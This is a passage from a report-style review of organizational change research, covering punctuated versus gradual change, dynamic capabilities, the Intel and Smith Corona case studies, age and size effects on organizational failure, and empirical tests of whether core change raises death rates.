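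Both studies covered computer companies, so the type of industry cannot easily explain why they point in different directions. But Romanelli and Tushman looked for transformations and asked how quickly each had happened, while Brown and Eisenhardt looked at how firms kept producing new products. A firm could fit both descriptions if it launched products at a steady pace for ten years and reorganized its divisions, leadership and strategy within a single year.

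### One shock, different responses

An industry can go through an upheaval without every organization in it doing so. *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions* (Meyer, Brooks and Goes, 1990) describes a study of 30 hospitals around San Francisco Bay, whose industry changed just as interviews were about to begin. In the six weeks before the first interviews, two of the hospitals merged, other organizations acquired three, and there were seven changes of chief executive. At that rate, the average hospital would have changed its chief executive twice a year. Yet these events affected at most 12 hospitals, so at least 18 of the 30 experienced none of them.

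The researchers had expected each hospital to adjust until it suited its environment again, but they gave up that framework because the environment had no stable state. That is also a problem for the episodic view, in which a short upheaval leads to a new period of stability. If conditions keep shifting, an organization that rebuilds itself to suit this year's rules may have to rebuild again next year.

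Meyer and colleagues classified theories by whether change is gradual or abrupt and whether it happens in one organization or across an industry. They called abrupt change in one organization "metamorphosis" and placed Tushman and Romanelli's model in this category. They called abrupt change across an industry "revolution". Either can occur without the other. For example, an industry might go through a revolution entirely by selection, with new organizations replacing old ones, which would not be evidence that individual organizations change in bursts.

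### How fast is rapid?

Researchers have to choose a time limit before they can call a transformation rapid. Suppose a company adopts a new strategy in March 2001, reorganizes its divisions in January 2002 and replaces most of its senior managers in November 2002. The first and last changes are 20 months apart, so the transformation would count as rapid under a two-year limit but not under a one-year limit.

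| Rule for a rapid transformation | Classification |
| --- | --- |
| All three changes within two years | One upheaval |
| All three changes within one year | Gradual change |
| At least two of the three within one year | One upheaval |

The company is the same in every row. It would count as evidence for punctuated equilibrium in a study that used the first rule, and as evidence against it in a study that used the second. The company counts as rapid again under the third rule, even with the shorter limit, so the number of changes required matters too.

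Imprecise dates add to the problem. If the records give only years, they list this company's change of strategy under 2001 and its changes to the other two elements under 2002. The same entries could describe a company that made all three changes between December and January, or one that took almost two years.

Some changes will also fall close together by chance. If a company makes each of the three changes once, at independent random times, the probability that all three fall within the limit is 3r² − 2r³, where r is the limit divided by the length of the company's record.

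| Length of record | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three within two years | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| All three within one year | 16% | 3% | 1% |

In a young industry where many firms last only a few years, a two-year limit could therefore make half of all transformations look like upheavals even if the changes were unrelated. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rapid transformations among the banks, which had about twenty years to spread out their changes. But the table assumes that each company changes each element only once, and companies that change them more often will produce more coincidences.

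The claim that small changes do not add up faces a similar difficulty. A manufacturer might raise the share of its revenue that comes from services by 4 percentage points a year, from 10 per cent to 50 per cent over a decade. A study that recorded a change of strategy only when the share moved by at least 10 points in a year would find ten years of stability, although comparing the first year with the last would show that the company had moved into another business. Van de Ven and Poole warn that researchers who expect a certain process can too easily find evidence for it in a complicated history. Researchers can do this without noticing when they choose a threshold.

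A fixed limit also means different things in different industries. Two years might be quick for a bank whose regulations change once a decade, but slow for a computer maker whose products are outdated in 18 months. Hannan and Freeman's definition of inertia suggests scaling the limit to how quickly the environment changes.

Researchers could report their results for several limits to show whether the conclusion depends on the limit chosen. They could also avoid a limit by dating every major change and examining the gaps between them. If organizations change in upheavals, most gaps should last a few months and a few should last many years, whereas continuous change should produce gaps of more similar length. This method requires dates accurate to within a few months, which annual records do not provide. Meyer and colleagues came closer by interviewing the hospitals' executives every six months.

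## The adaptation view: the ability to change can be built

The adaptation view holds that organizations can build the ability to change. One that often reorganizes, for example, may get better at it. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management*, Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997) gave this ability its usual name, dynamic capability. They defined it as a firm's ability to "integrate, build, and reconfigure" its own competences and those of outsiders it works with when its environment is changing rapidly. They regarded reconfiguring as a skill that firms learn, and thought it became easier with practice.

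### A routine for changing routines

Teece and colleagues conceded a good deal to the selection view. Firms can't simply buy a competence, because it lies in how people work together. Firms also tend to learn things close to what they already do. But Teece and colleagues thought managers could do something about these limits.

The best argument for the adaptation view challenges Hannan and Freeman's assumption that whatever makes a structure reproducible also makes it hard to change. *What are the sources of capability dynamism* quotes Maurizio Zollo and Sidney Winter's 2002 definition of a dynamic capability as "a learned and stable pattern of collective activity" that systematically modifies an organization's operating routines. Such a pattern can be as reproducible as a routine like payroll. A supermarket chain, for example, might convert forty shops a year to new layouts, using the same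 team, checklist and week of retraining each time. The shops would keep changing while the method stayed the same, and customers would hardly notice the disruption. Selection for reliability would then not favor a chain that cannot convert its shops.

The example also shows the weak point of the argument. The chain has practised only one kind of peripheral change, so its conversion team may be of little help if customers stop visiting shops and order groceries online.

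Teece and colleagues also gave a reason to be wary of changing many things at once. People learn by trying something and seeing what happens, and they can't do this if they can't tell which change caused which result. If the furniture maker converts everything in a single year and sales then fall, it won't know what to fix.

In 2007 Teece divided dynamic capability into three processes, which *Dynamic capabilities theory* lists as sensing opportunities and threats, seizing the opportunities, and transforming assets and routines to suit the market. A publisher of road maps, for instance, would have to notice that drivers were turning to satellite navigation, pay for a digital map while paper maps still earned most of its revenue, and eventually retrain its cartographers and sell its printing works. It could do the first two well and still fail by keeping the printing works too long.

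### Practices that firms have in common

Teece and colleagues thought that these abilities were largely peculiar to each firm and hard to copy. Eisenhardt and Martin (2000), in *Dynamic Capabilities*, argued instead that dynamic capabilities are familiar processes, such as developing products, forming alliances and buying other companies, and that the effective versions look much alike from firm to firm. In pharmaceutical research, for example, effective firms have strong links to outside scientists. One way to maintain these links is to reward staff for publishing. Some companies already did this by chance, others adopted it because they were near a research university, and others adopted it after a change of leadership, but most ended up with the practice.

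Eisenhardt and Martin concluded that if firms can arrive at a practice by so many routes, it will not give any of them a lasting competitive advantage. The same finding is encouraging for an organization that only wants to survive, because it can learn from what others do.

Eisenhardt and Martin also reviewed evidence on how firms acquire such practices. In one study of alliances, having a dedicated alliance department predicted success better than experience alone did. In another study, of 241 acquisitions by 120 American firms, a moderate number of small mistakes led to better acquisition skills. Eisenhardt and Martin's explanation is that people pay little attention to a success and become defensive after a large failure, but a small failure makes them examine what they did.

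The right kind of practice depends on how fast the market moves. Gary Pisano compared 23 projects to develop manufacturing processes for drugs. In chemical firms, where the underlying theory was well developed, analysing the process thoroughly before trying it worked better. In biotechnology, which was changing faster, early trials worked better. In very fast markets, Eisenhardt and Martin expected effective firms to rely on a few simple rules. Yahoo let its managers arrange alliances as they liked under two rules: no deal could be exclusive, and the basic service had to be free to users.

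In this account, a firm's routines for change are also subject to inertia. In slower markets, firms practise these routines until they become hard to alter. In fast markets, the routines are so sparse that people easily forget them, especially when staff turnover is high, so a firm can lose its ability to change even if its rivals do nothing.

### Keeping new work apart

Teece and colleagues suggested that a radically new product may do better in a separate subsidiary, which can develop processes to suit it. Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman added the condition that the new unit share senior leadership with the established business. In what they call an ambidextrous organization, the new unit has its own staff and ways of working, but a single top team divides the money between the two and decides what they will share. If the balance maker were organized this way, its electronics unit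 could skip the 18-month durability test and hire its own engineers, and the top team would make sure that the unit could still use the company's name and sales force.

Such an organization can explore and exploit at once without asking the same people to do both. But the conflict between the two moves to the top team, which has to keep paying for a unit that loses money and may take customers from the business that supports it. If most of the team rose through the old business, they may close the unit or merge it into the factory, as happened to the electronics laboratory at Smith Corona.

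### Intel leaves memory chips

According to Burgelman's Stanford teaching case *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991), Intel invented the dynamic random access memory chip, or DRAM, and had historically seen itself as "the DRAM company". In a passage reproduced by the business website Commoncog, Andrew Grove, one of Intel's leaders, later wrote that even with about a dozen competitors "Intel still stood for memories". Japanese producers then overtook Intel. Rumelt explains in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that they had more automated plants and controlled their processes more tightly, so fewer of their chips were defective and each cost less to make. In 1985 Intel decided to leave the DRAM business.

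By then much of the change had already taken place. Chip factories make many chips from each silicon wafer, and Intel's managers allocated factory capacity by the margin each product earned per wafer. If a wafer of memory chips earned $400 above its costs and a wafer of microprocessors earned $300, memory would get capacity first. If competitors then cut their prices and the margin on the memory wafer fell to $100, planners would give microprocessors priority without anyone having to decide what kind of company Intel was. Eisenhardt and Martin, drawing on Robert Burgelman's research, write that Intel became a microprocessor company well before its senior managers recognized it.

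Burgelman treated this as selection within a firm. His *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation*, based on a field study of Intel, examines how internal selection may combine with selection by the environment to explain which organizations survive. Product lines compete for factory space much as companies compete for customers, and when a product line loses, the company can survive by moving its people and equipment to another. Burgelman's *Progress model of strategic business exit* (1996) maps what managers at different levels did to redirect resources in this way.

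The case supports the adaptation view less than it first seems to. The allocation rule applied only to products that Intel already made, so it does not explain where microprocessors came from. The rule was also based only on immediate returns, so it could have led Intel into a competency trap. If microprocessors had needed five unprofitable years before they earned more per wafer, the rule would have kept the factories making memory chips. Rumelt also points out that the formal decision to leave memory chips was easier than most because the microprocessor business was profitable and growing.

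### Smith Corona stays with typewriters

In 1980 Smith Corona had about half of the American typewriter market and employed more than 4,000 people. It closed in 2001. In *Trying to Become a Different Type of Company*, Danneels (2010) reconstructed those two decades from thousands of pages of records and from interviews with 17 of the company's former top managers and directors.

The company had already made one difficult change. Most of its engineers were mechanical engineers, so in 1976 it opened an electronics laboratory in Connecticut, far from its factory in New York State. Its first electronic typewriter, launched in 1980, cost $25 million to develop and introduce, about an eighth of that year's sales. The electronic design cut the number of parts from about 3,300 to 400, and much of the manufacturing process had to change. Operating losses from 1981 to 1985 came to $114.6 million, and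 the change would have looked like a failure in 1985. Then the new machines began to sell, and by fiscal 1988 the company's operating margin was 19.5 per cent.

Smith Corona had closed the Connecticut laboratory in 1982 and moved the work next to the factory. From the mid-1980s its engineers mainly refined typewriters and word processors and made them cheaper to produce. When personal computers began to replace both, the company had no new technology of its own to sell. It decided to put its name on other companies' products. In 1991 it launched computers made with the Taiwanese manufacturer Acer. Reviewers liked them, and they matched competitors on price and performance, but few people bought them, and Smith Corona gave up after nine months. Fax machines, laminators, desks and lamps followed. In 1995 products unrelated to typewriters and word processors brought in $11.8 million of the company's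 $196.3 million in sales, or 6 per cent. (Danneels elsewhere gives 11.8 per cent, apparently by mistaking the dollar figure for a percentage.)

Danneels blames what he calls resource cognition, meaning managers' beliefs about what their company's resources are and what else they could be used for. Smith Corona's managers thought the brand would sell anything for a small office, but customers associated it with typewriters, and no potential buyer of the company would pay much for the name. When Danneels asked whether anyone had considered how far the brand could stretch, a former chief executive replied, "We never looked at it that way, and that's an oversight." Managers also never considered using the factory's skill in mechanical and electronic assembly to make other products. After a first bankruptcy in 1995, new leaders tried the same brand strategy again, spending $10 million on advertising.

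Beliefs may not be the whole explanation. A former chief operating officer told Danneels that even 15 years later he did not know what the company should have developed instead. Making other products in the old factory might have worked, but nobody tried it. Danneels argues that a shortage of money did not stop the company from building new skills, since it reduced its debt after 1989, but he also writes that it could not afford to buy another firm. The interviews took place years after the events, so a director's memory of having been right about computers may be unreliable.

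Still, the case suggests that practice at one kind of change does not always help with another. Smith Corona had moved from mechanical to electric to electronic typewriters and then to word processors, keeping its customers each time. That experience did not help it sell computers, and may have hurt if managers concluded that customers would buy anything with the company's name on it. Intel's allocation rule would not have helped either. Ribbons and other supplies had gross margins of 50 to 70 per cent, so a planner who compared margins would have favored typewriters until the end.

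### Circularity, regress and cost

Richard Arend and Philip Bromiley objected in 2009 that researchers tend to infer a dynamic capability from a firm's success and then use it to explain that success. Teece and colleagues come close to doing this in a footnote on Microsoft's turn towards the internet in the 1990s. They were impressed by Microsoft's organizational capacity to shift strategy, but the evidence they mention for that capacity is the shift itself. If Microsoft had not shifted, they could have said that it lacked the capacity.

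Eisenhardt and Martin had answered earlier versions of this objection by defining dynamic capabilities in terms of their effect on a firm's resources rather than its profits. A firm can therefore have dynamic capabilities and still do badly. Smith Corona had several by this definition, because it developed products, formed an alliance and sold plants. The definition makes the theory testable but weaker, and Eisenhardt and Martin accept that dynamic capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for competitive advantage. To make a stronger claim, researchers have to specify which versions are effective, and they learn that by comparing firms that did well with firms that did not. This is legitimate as long as they then test the answer on different firms.

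In 1994 David Collis also objected that the explanation never ends. If the supermarket chain's routine for converting shops becomes obsolete, the chain needs another routine for replacing it, and that one may become obsolete too. Eisenhardt and Martin reply that product development and alliances are specific activities, which researchers can study without tracing the routines that change them. That is true, but Collis's objection still supports a milder claim, that no routine for change prepares an organization for every change. Routines for change and ordinary routines also overlap in practice. At Intel, an ordinary rule for scheduling factories helped change the company's main business.

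Winter pointed out in 2003 that organizations can instead do without a standing capability and deal with a change when it comes, which he called ad hoc problem solving. In an invented example, a company spends $2 million a year on a team for reorganizing. A major change costs $3 million with the team and $11 million without it. The team therefore saves $8 million each time, and it pays for itself only if major changes come more often than once every four years.

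| Years between major changes | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per change with a standing team | $7 million | $11 million | $23 million |
| Cost per change without one | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |

The example overstates the team's value where change is rare, because people who have not reorganized anything for ten years will have lost some of their skill. But it also understates that value by leaving out the chance that an improvised response will kill the company. If improvising raises that chance by 20 percentage points and the company is worth $100 million, the team saves a further $20 million per change on average, and it is worth keeping even if major changes are up to 14 years apart. Winter's disagreement with the stronger versions of the adaptation view therefore depends on how often an improvised change is fatal, which is the quantity in Hannan and Freeman's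 Theorem 4.

### What surveys can show

*The Architecture of Dynamic Capability Research*, a 2016 review, calls the approach a leading framework for explaining how firms survive and grow, but adds that many questions remain about what dynamic capabilities are and how they relate to performance. Much of the statistical evidence comes from questionnaires. Typically, a manager rates how well the company spots opportunities and rearranges its resources, and on the same day rates its performance against competitors.

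*The Essence of Dynamic Capabilities and their Measurement* compares such measures with what the theory requires. Researchers should distinguish dynamic from ordinary capabilities, treat performance as an indirect result, and follow change over time. They should also focus more on which types of capability a firm has than on how much of one it has. A single questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7 measures only how much of a capability a firm has at one point in time.

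It can also produce a correlation where none exists. Suppose that capability and performance are unrelated, but that 30 per cent of the variation in each rating reflects the manager's general opinion of the company. Managers who like their company will give it high marks for both, and the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.30. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Stav Fainshmidt and colleagues found that organizations with stronger dynamic capabilities tended to perform better. Combining studies reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the studies share. If a hundred studies had the bias in this example, their average correlation would still be about 0.30.

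Using profits from company accounts instead of the manager's rating would remove much of this bias. It would not show whether research laboratories and alliance departments raise profits or whether profitable companies are simply more able to afford them. It would also still leave out companies that had failed. A survey of office equipment makers in 2002 would have missed Smith Corona, which had tried nearly every method of renewal in the literature. A researcher could include such companies by starting before the shock. Organization charts and annual reports from 1985 would show which firms had a separate unit for new technology or an alliance department, and the researcher could then follow every firm until it changed, closed or found a buyer.

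## Are young and small organizations more flexible, or only more fragile?

People often expect new and small organizations to adapt easily because they have few rules and little equipment to write off. Hannan and Freeman agreed that such organizations are easier to change, but thought the same lack of settled routines also makes them more likely to die. If so, some of the change in a population of young organizations comes from closures and replacements, which an observer could mistake for flexibility.

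### Why new and small organizations die

Stinchcombe traced the liability of newness to problems that older organizations have already solved. At a new veterinary clinic, for example, the nurses may know how to handle animals, but nobody has settled who orders vaccines or who may waive a bill. The staff have to invent these roles and then learn them. Stinchcombe wrote that this process has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency" (quoted on the web page *Liability of Newness*). The staff are also strangers to one another, and the clinic has few outside ties, since most local pet owners already have a vet.

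The clinic can at least copy other clinics and hire people who have worked in them. Stinchcombe thought that new types of organization were especially likely to need new roles, and their founders have nothing to copy.

Small organizations have additional problems, which Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster described in *Even Dwarfs Started Small* (1986). They have more trouble raising capital, and tax rules can encourage their owners to sell to a larger company. They lose good candidates to employers that offer security and promotion. Regulation also burdens them more in proportion to their size. A rule that requires 200 hours of paperwork a year uses 2 per cent of the working time of a five-person firm but only 0.02 per cent of a 500-person firm's. These problems don't disappear as a firm gets older, whereas the clinic's roles should settle with time even if it never grows.

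### What the selection view says about age and size

In Hannan and Freeman's theory, inertia increases with age (Theorem 2) and death rates fall with age (Theorem 3). Both theorems follow from the assumption that organizations reproduce their structures more faithfully as they get older. Hannan and Freeman assumed rather than derived that larger organizations have more inertia and lower death rates than smaller ones of the same class.

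Most research has tested Theorem 3, which concerns closures, because registers record them. Data on closures can't test Theorem 2, which concerns how readily living organizations change. One way to test it is to look at the earlier inventions that a firm's patents cite, which roughly indicate how far its research has moved. By this measure, older firms move more slowly. But patents reflect only a firm's technology, so the measure would miss a company that kept patenting in the same field while changing whom it serves.

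Hannan and Freeman's less familiar conclusion is that small organizations attempt core changes more often than large ones but are also more likely to die in the attempt. The theory does not predict which group completes more changes, because that depends on how large these two differences are. Suppose 30 of 100 small organizations and 16 of 100 large ones attempt a core change, and every organization that survives the attempt completes it. If 18 of the small ones and 2 of the large ones die, 12 small organizations and 14 large ones will have changed. If only 9 of the small ones die, 21 small organizations will have changed, compared with the same 14 large ones.

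Hannan and Freeman made an exception for small organizations that simply extend a leader's will. A translator with two assistants can switch from legal contracts to film subtitles almost as soon as she decides to. They thought that populations of such organizations may change as much by adaptation as by selection. The exception stops applying once the leader delegates real authority, because other people then have their own responsibilities and working habits.

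A leader who can change an organization quickly may not want to. In the Stanford project, for example, founder-led firms tended to keep their original blueprint. Many of those firms had probably grown too large to be an extension of one person's will, but an organization small enough to be one is still only as flexible as its leader.

### Does the danger start on the first day?

Studies have found different relationships between an organization's age and its risk of failure. Henderson (1999), in *Age dependence*, sorted them under three labels. Under the liability of newness, the death rate falls from the start. Under the liability of adolescence, it starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. Under the liability of obsolescence, it rises as organizations age and suit their environment less well.

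The best-known early evidence that new organizations are more likely to fail came from John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan (1983), who compared American labour unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. Death rates fell with age in all three populations, which differ so much that the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one industry.

Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler (1990) used German business registrations to argue that a firm's risk of failure peaks in adolescence, not at founding. A new firm begins with money and goodwill, and its founders want to give it a fair trial. A firm that loses $5,000 a month can last one year on $60,000 and two years on $120,000. Larger starting resources therefore delay failure and move the peak to a later age.

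*Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, a later test, found that a log-logistic model with such a peak described new establishments fairly well across industries, although the industries differed considerably. One version of the log-logistic curve is

death rate = 2t / (T² + t²)

where t is the firm's age and T is the age at which the rate peaks. If the peak comes at 24 months, the monthly death rate is about 0.003 at one month, 0.042 at the peak and 0.016 after ten years. A log-logistic curve can either fall from the start or rise once and then fall. It can't rise again in old age, so a good fit is evidence for adolescence over newness but does not rule out obsolescence.

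The evidence for a low initial failure rate also depends on when the researcher starts counting. Someone who gives up on a business idea after two months may never register a company, so no register will list the closure. People who do register have usually raised some money and committed themselves, so few of them close at once. A register could therefore show few failures in the first months even if ventures are most likely to fail at the beginning.

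Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, avoided most of this problem by using a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were just starting businesses. They dated each of 1,030 ventures from its founders' first activity and used yearly interviews up to 2011. About half closed during the study. The death rate fell steadily from 0.031 a month at the start to 0.015 at the fortieth month. Over a full year, those rates would close about 31 and 16 per cent of ventures respectively.

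Yang and Aldrich contrast their highest rate, which they elsewhere give as 0.026, with a peak of 0.018 in Brüderl and Schüssler's study of registered firms in Munich. They attribute the difference to early deaths that are missing from registers. That probably explains part of it, but the studies also cover different countries and periods.

It is also unclear whether the abandoned ventures were ever organizations. More than half of the ventures had a single owner, and when an owner quit, somebody else was still working on the venture in only 8 per cent of cases. Most of the ventures that closed would therefore fail this report's test that an organization must survive the departure of any one member. Some earlier researchers left such attempts out for a similar reason. But Stinchcombe was concerned with the difficulty of building an organization, and a study that starts after registration leaves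 out much of it. The two curves are compatible if the danger is high while people try to start an organization, drops once they have committed themselves and raised money, and rises again when the money runs short.

The same study casts some doubt on the idea that new organizations depend on a fixed starting stock of resources. The ventures received an average of about $33,000 in their first twelve months and about $62,000 after that. A few large ventures probably account for much of both averages, but founders were able to add money when their initial funds ran down.

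Yang and Aldrich found that few founding conditions improved a venture's chances of survival, whereas later work on routines and outside recognition did. They measured this work by steps such as retaining an accountant, signing an ownership agreement and joining a trade association. The results held after they controlled for whether the venture had revenue or made a profit. Founders who privately expected to succeed may have been more willing to pay an accountant, so the steps may explain only part of the improvement. If the steps do help, young organizations survive by acquiring the routines that, according to Hannan and Freeman, will later make them hard to change.

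### Is it age or size?

Most organizations start small, and the survivors tend to grow. A researcher who compares young organizations with old ones is therefore also comparing small with large. In the following hypothetical population, 90 of 100 young organizations are small, but only 30 of 100 old ones are.

| Yearly death rate | Young | Old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small organizations | 15% | 20% |
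| Large organizations | 4% | 8% |
| All organizations | 13.9% | 11.6% |

Old organizations die more often than young ones of the same size, yet the bottom row makes the young ones look more likely to die. To avoid this error, a researcher needs to know each organization's size every year. Size at founding is not enough, because organizations that all began with five people may differ greatly in size twenty years later.

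In *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die* (1994), David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan studied New York City credit unions from 1914 to 1990. Small credit unions failed more often than large ones, and among those of the same current size, older ones failed more often than younger ones. Credit unions that were both old and small were therefore most at risk. A study that did not measure growth could easily have found that older ones failed less often.

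Size does not explain every finding that young organizations are at greater risk. In *Establishment exits in Germany*, Fackler, Schnabel and Wagner (2016) examined age and size in West German data from 1975 to 2006. The risk of closure fell as establishments got larger, and it was substantially higher for those no more than five years old. An establishment is a single workplace, so some of these closures may have been branches of healthy firms. Small size was associated with higher risk in both the German and the New York data, while the effect of age differed, so small size is the more dependable warning sign.

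Even if size were measured perfectly, a falling death rate would not prove that organizations become safer as they age. Suppose half of all new organizations have a constant 30 per cent chance of dying each year, and the other half have a constant 5 per cent chance. The death rate for the whole group starts at 17.5 per cent and falls to about 9.5 per cent after five years, because most of the weak organizations have died. This pattern looks like Theorem 3, but no organization has learned anything or become more reliable.

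In *Structural embeddedness and the liability of newness among nonprofit organizations*, Mark Hager, Joseph Galaskiewicz and Jeff Larson (2004) found that younger and smaller nonprofits in the Minneapolis–St Paul area were also more likely to close. They were particularly interested in Stinchcombe's point about outside ties, which for a nonprofit include those with donors, volunteers and government funders. These ties are hard to separate from age because they take years to build, and a nonprofit that is already in trouble may lose them before it closes. A nonprofit may also close because it has finished its work, which is not a sign of fragility.

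### What goes wrong with age

A rise in death rates among old organizations contradicts Theorem 3 but may support Theorem 2. If organizations become harder to change as they age, a shift in the environment should leave the oldest ones with the most outdated structures. Obsolescence would then result from inertia. But old organizations might also deteriorate in a stable environment, for example by accumulating rules and internal disputes. Researchers call this senescence. A senescent organization might recover by clearing out old rules, while an obsolete one may have to change its core.

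*Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, separates obsolescence from senescence by distinguishing the age of an organization from the age of its design. A commune founded in 1845 on a plan from 1825 would be a new organization with a twenty-year-old design. If communes die because their designs are obsolete, this commune should be in more danger than one founded the same year on a new plan, but if they die of senescence, the age of the plan should not matter.

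The study found strong evidence that communes benefit from maturing and also suffer from senescence. Older designs had an advantage too, because people had come to accept them, and there was weaker evidence that designs became obsolete. Maturing and senescence operate at once, and the death rate depends on which is stronger at a given age, so communes fit neither a simple liability of newness nor a simple liability of old age. The findings also suggest that an old organization can develop internal problems even when its original design still works.

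### Counting attempts, completions and deaths

These death rates don't show whether young or small organizations are more flexible. To find out, a researcher would have to record attempts at core change and follow each one to its end. The figures below are hypothetical results from one year of such a study.

| | 200 small organizations | 200 large organizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted a core change | 60 | 20 |
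| Completed it | 30 | 12 |
| Returned to the old structure | 12 | 6 |
| Died during the attempt | 18 | 2 |
| Died without attempting a change | 28 of 140 | 9 of 180 |

The small organizations attempted three times as many changes as the large ones and completed two and a half times as many, but only half of their attempts succeeded, compared with 60 per cent for the large organizations. They were also more fragile, whether or not they tried to change. Among small organizations, 30 per cent of those that attempted a change died, compared with 20 per cent of those that did not try to change their core. Among large organizations, the figures were 10 and 5 per cent. These differences, 10 percentage points for small organizations and 5 for large ones, are a better guide to the danger of change than the death rates among those that attempted it. Even the differences could mislead if organizations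 already in trouble were more likely to attempt a change.

A survey at the end of the year would reach only the survivors. It would find that 30 of the 154 remaining small organizations, or 19 per cent, had changed their core, but those 30 are only 15 per cent of the original 200. For large organizations, both figures would be about 6 per cent. Surveys of survivors therefore overstate how flexible small organizations are, because more of the unsuccessful ones have disappeared.

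Attempts at change are hardest to count in the smallest organizations. A large company that reorganizes leaves board minutes, budgets and announcements. Three people can agree over lunch to change their group's purpose, give up the plan a month later and leave no record of either decision. To count such attempts, a researcher would need to interview small groups every few months, starting before anyone knew which would survive.

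## Does changing the core make an organization more likely to fail?

Licences, official filings and trade directories often show when organizations completed a change and when they closed, though abandoned plans are rarely recorded. Since the mid-1980s, researchers have used these records to test Theorem 4, Hannan and Freeman's claim that reorganizing raises an organization's death rate. Some found that change raised the death rate, some found no effect, and some found that it lowered it.

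### How the tests work

Researchers usually use event-history analysis, following every organization in a population until it dies or the records end. For each short period, they record the organization's age and size, whether it has changed yet, and whether it died. A newspaper that opens in 1890, becomes a daily in 1900 and closes in 1912 counts as unchanged for ten years and as changed for twelve. If researchers instead sorted newspapers by whether they ever changed, the changers would look misleadingly long-lived, because a newspaper has to survive ten years before it can change in its eleventh.

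The researchers then fit an equation such as

death rate = exp(b₀ + b₁·age + b₂·size + b₃·change)

where "change" is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. If b₃ is 0, changing makes no difference. If it is 0.7, changing doubles the death rate, because exp(0.7) is about 2.

### Early results

Kelly and Amburgey credit Singh, House and Tucker with the first test of the theorem, a 1986 study of voluntary organizations in Toronto. Organizations that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail, and those that replaced their chief executive were less likely to fail. Organizations that changed their goals or structure were no more likely to fail. Hannan and Freeman ranked goals as the feature most resistant to change, so if the most resistant features are also the most dangerous to alter, changing goals should have done the most damage.

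Kelly and Amburgey's study covered 136 American airlines, 62 of which failed between 1962 and 1985. An airline could change its strategy by moving between one product and several (passengers, mail, parcels and heavy freight), or by buying other businesses and selling them again. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the death rate. The table shows the study's coefficients, converted with the equation above.

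| Change of strategy | Times it happened | Death rate multiplied by | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From several products to one | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| From one product to several | 25 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.6 |
| Selling other businesses | 10 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 6.1 |
| Buying other businesses | 34 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.4 |

Every range includes an increase of more than a third, so the study did not show that change was harmless. If the coefficients are standardized, as Kelly and Amburgey say, the ranges for a single change are even wider. Some of the changes may also have been minor. The average airline earned 91 per cent of its revenue from its largest product, and a passenger airline that began to carry a little mail would have counted as changing its core. Counting acquired airlines as failures does not explain the result, because Kelly and Amburgey reached the same conclusion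 when they left those airlines out.

In October 1978 the American government stopped controlling which airlines could enter the market and what they could charge. Kelly and Amburgey expected airlines to change strategy more often afterwards, but found that they did so less often. Once they allowed for each airline's past changes, only the decline in buying and selling other businesses remained significant. They suggest that airlines were putting their money back into flying. Airlines were also reorganizing in ways that the study did not record, such as replacing linear routes with hubs.

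Heather Haveman found more favourable effects of change in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (1992), a study of California savings and loan associations during a fundamental upheaval in their business. Most of the changes she examined improved financial performance, and three lowered the chance of failure. Kelly and Amburgey, citing a 1990 draft, had described three changes that raised the chance of failure, so their review gives the wrong impression of her work. Haveman argued that change can help when conditions have shifted dramatically and the new activity builds on what an organization already knows. For example, a savings association that moves from home loans to other property loans can still use its valuers and credit checks.

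### The move and the destination

Changing its core can make an organization more likely to fail at first but less likely to fail later. In a hypothetical newspaper industry, 6 per cent of weeklies and 3 per cent of established dailies close each year. A weekly that becomes a daily has a 9 per cent chance of closing in the first year, while its staff learn to meet a nightly deadline, and a 3 per cent chance each year after that.

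In their first year, newly converted dailies close at three times the rate of established dailies, which in turn close at half the rate of weeklies. The first difference measures the effect of the move, and the second measures the effect of being a daily. A researcher who records only whether a paper has changed will combine these effects. Over the first five years after the change, converted papers close at an average rate of a little over 4 per cent a year, so changing seems safer than remaining a weekly, and the average hides the higher risk in the first year.

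Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003), in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, credit this distinction to Barnett and Carroll, who in 1995 called the two parts the process and content effects of change. To separate them, researchers usually add to the equation a measure of the organization's new position and a clock that starts when the organization changes. Kelly and Amburgey accounted for how specialized each airline was, but they had no such clock. Their equation gives a change the same effect in its first month as in its fifteenth year, so they could easily have missed a brief rise in the risk of failure.

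*Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) studied 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years and found that a newspaper's death rate rose immediately after a change, then declined with time. The effect also depended on when in its life the newspaper changed. This fits Hannan and Freeman's argument that reorganizing exposes an organization to the risks of being new again, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that change disrupts work until staff have learned their new tasks.

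Dobrev and colleagues tested the claim on American car makers from 1885 to 1981, using records of 2,197 firms, many of them tiny and short-lived. They counted a firm as changing its core when the midpoint of its engine range, measured in horsepower, moved from one year to the next. They counted it as failed if it disbanded or left car making, but not if another company took it over. They controlled for the firm's position, including the breadth of its engine range, its distance from the four largest producers and the number of rivals making similar engines. The results supported the prediction that the process of changing the core raises the risk of failure.

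Separating the two effects has not settled the dispute. *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, 2002) lists studies on both sides. Those that found short-term harm include one of American bicycle makers and one of organizations representing women and racial minorities. Two studies of wineries found the opposite, as did a 1996 study by Carroll and Teo of technical innovation among American car makers. The Carroll and Teo study covered almost the same years as the one by Dobrev and colleagues, and the two share an author. The choice of industry therefore can't fully explain why results differ.

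### Strong firms expand and weak firms replace their leaders

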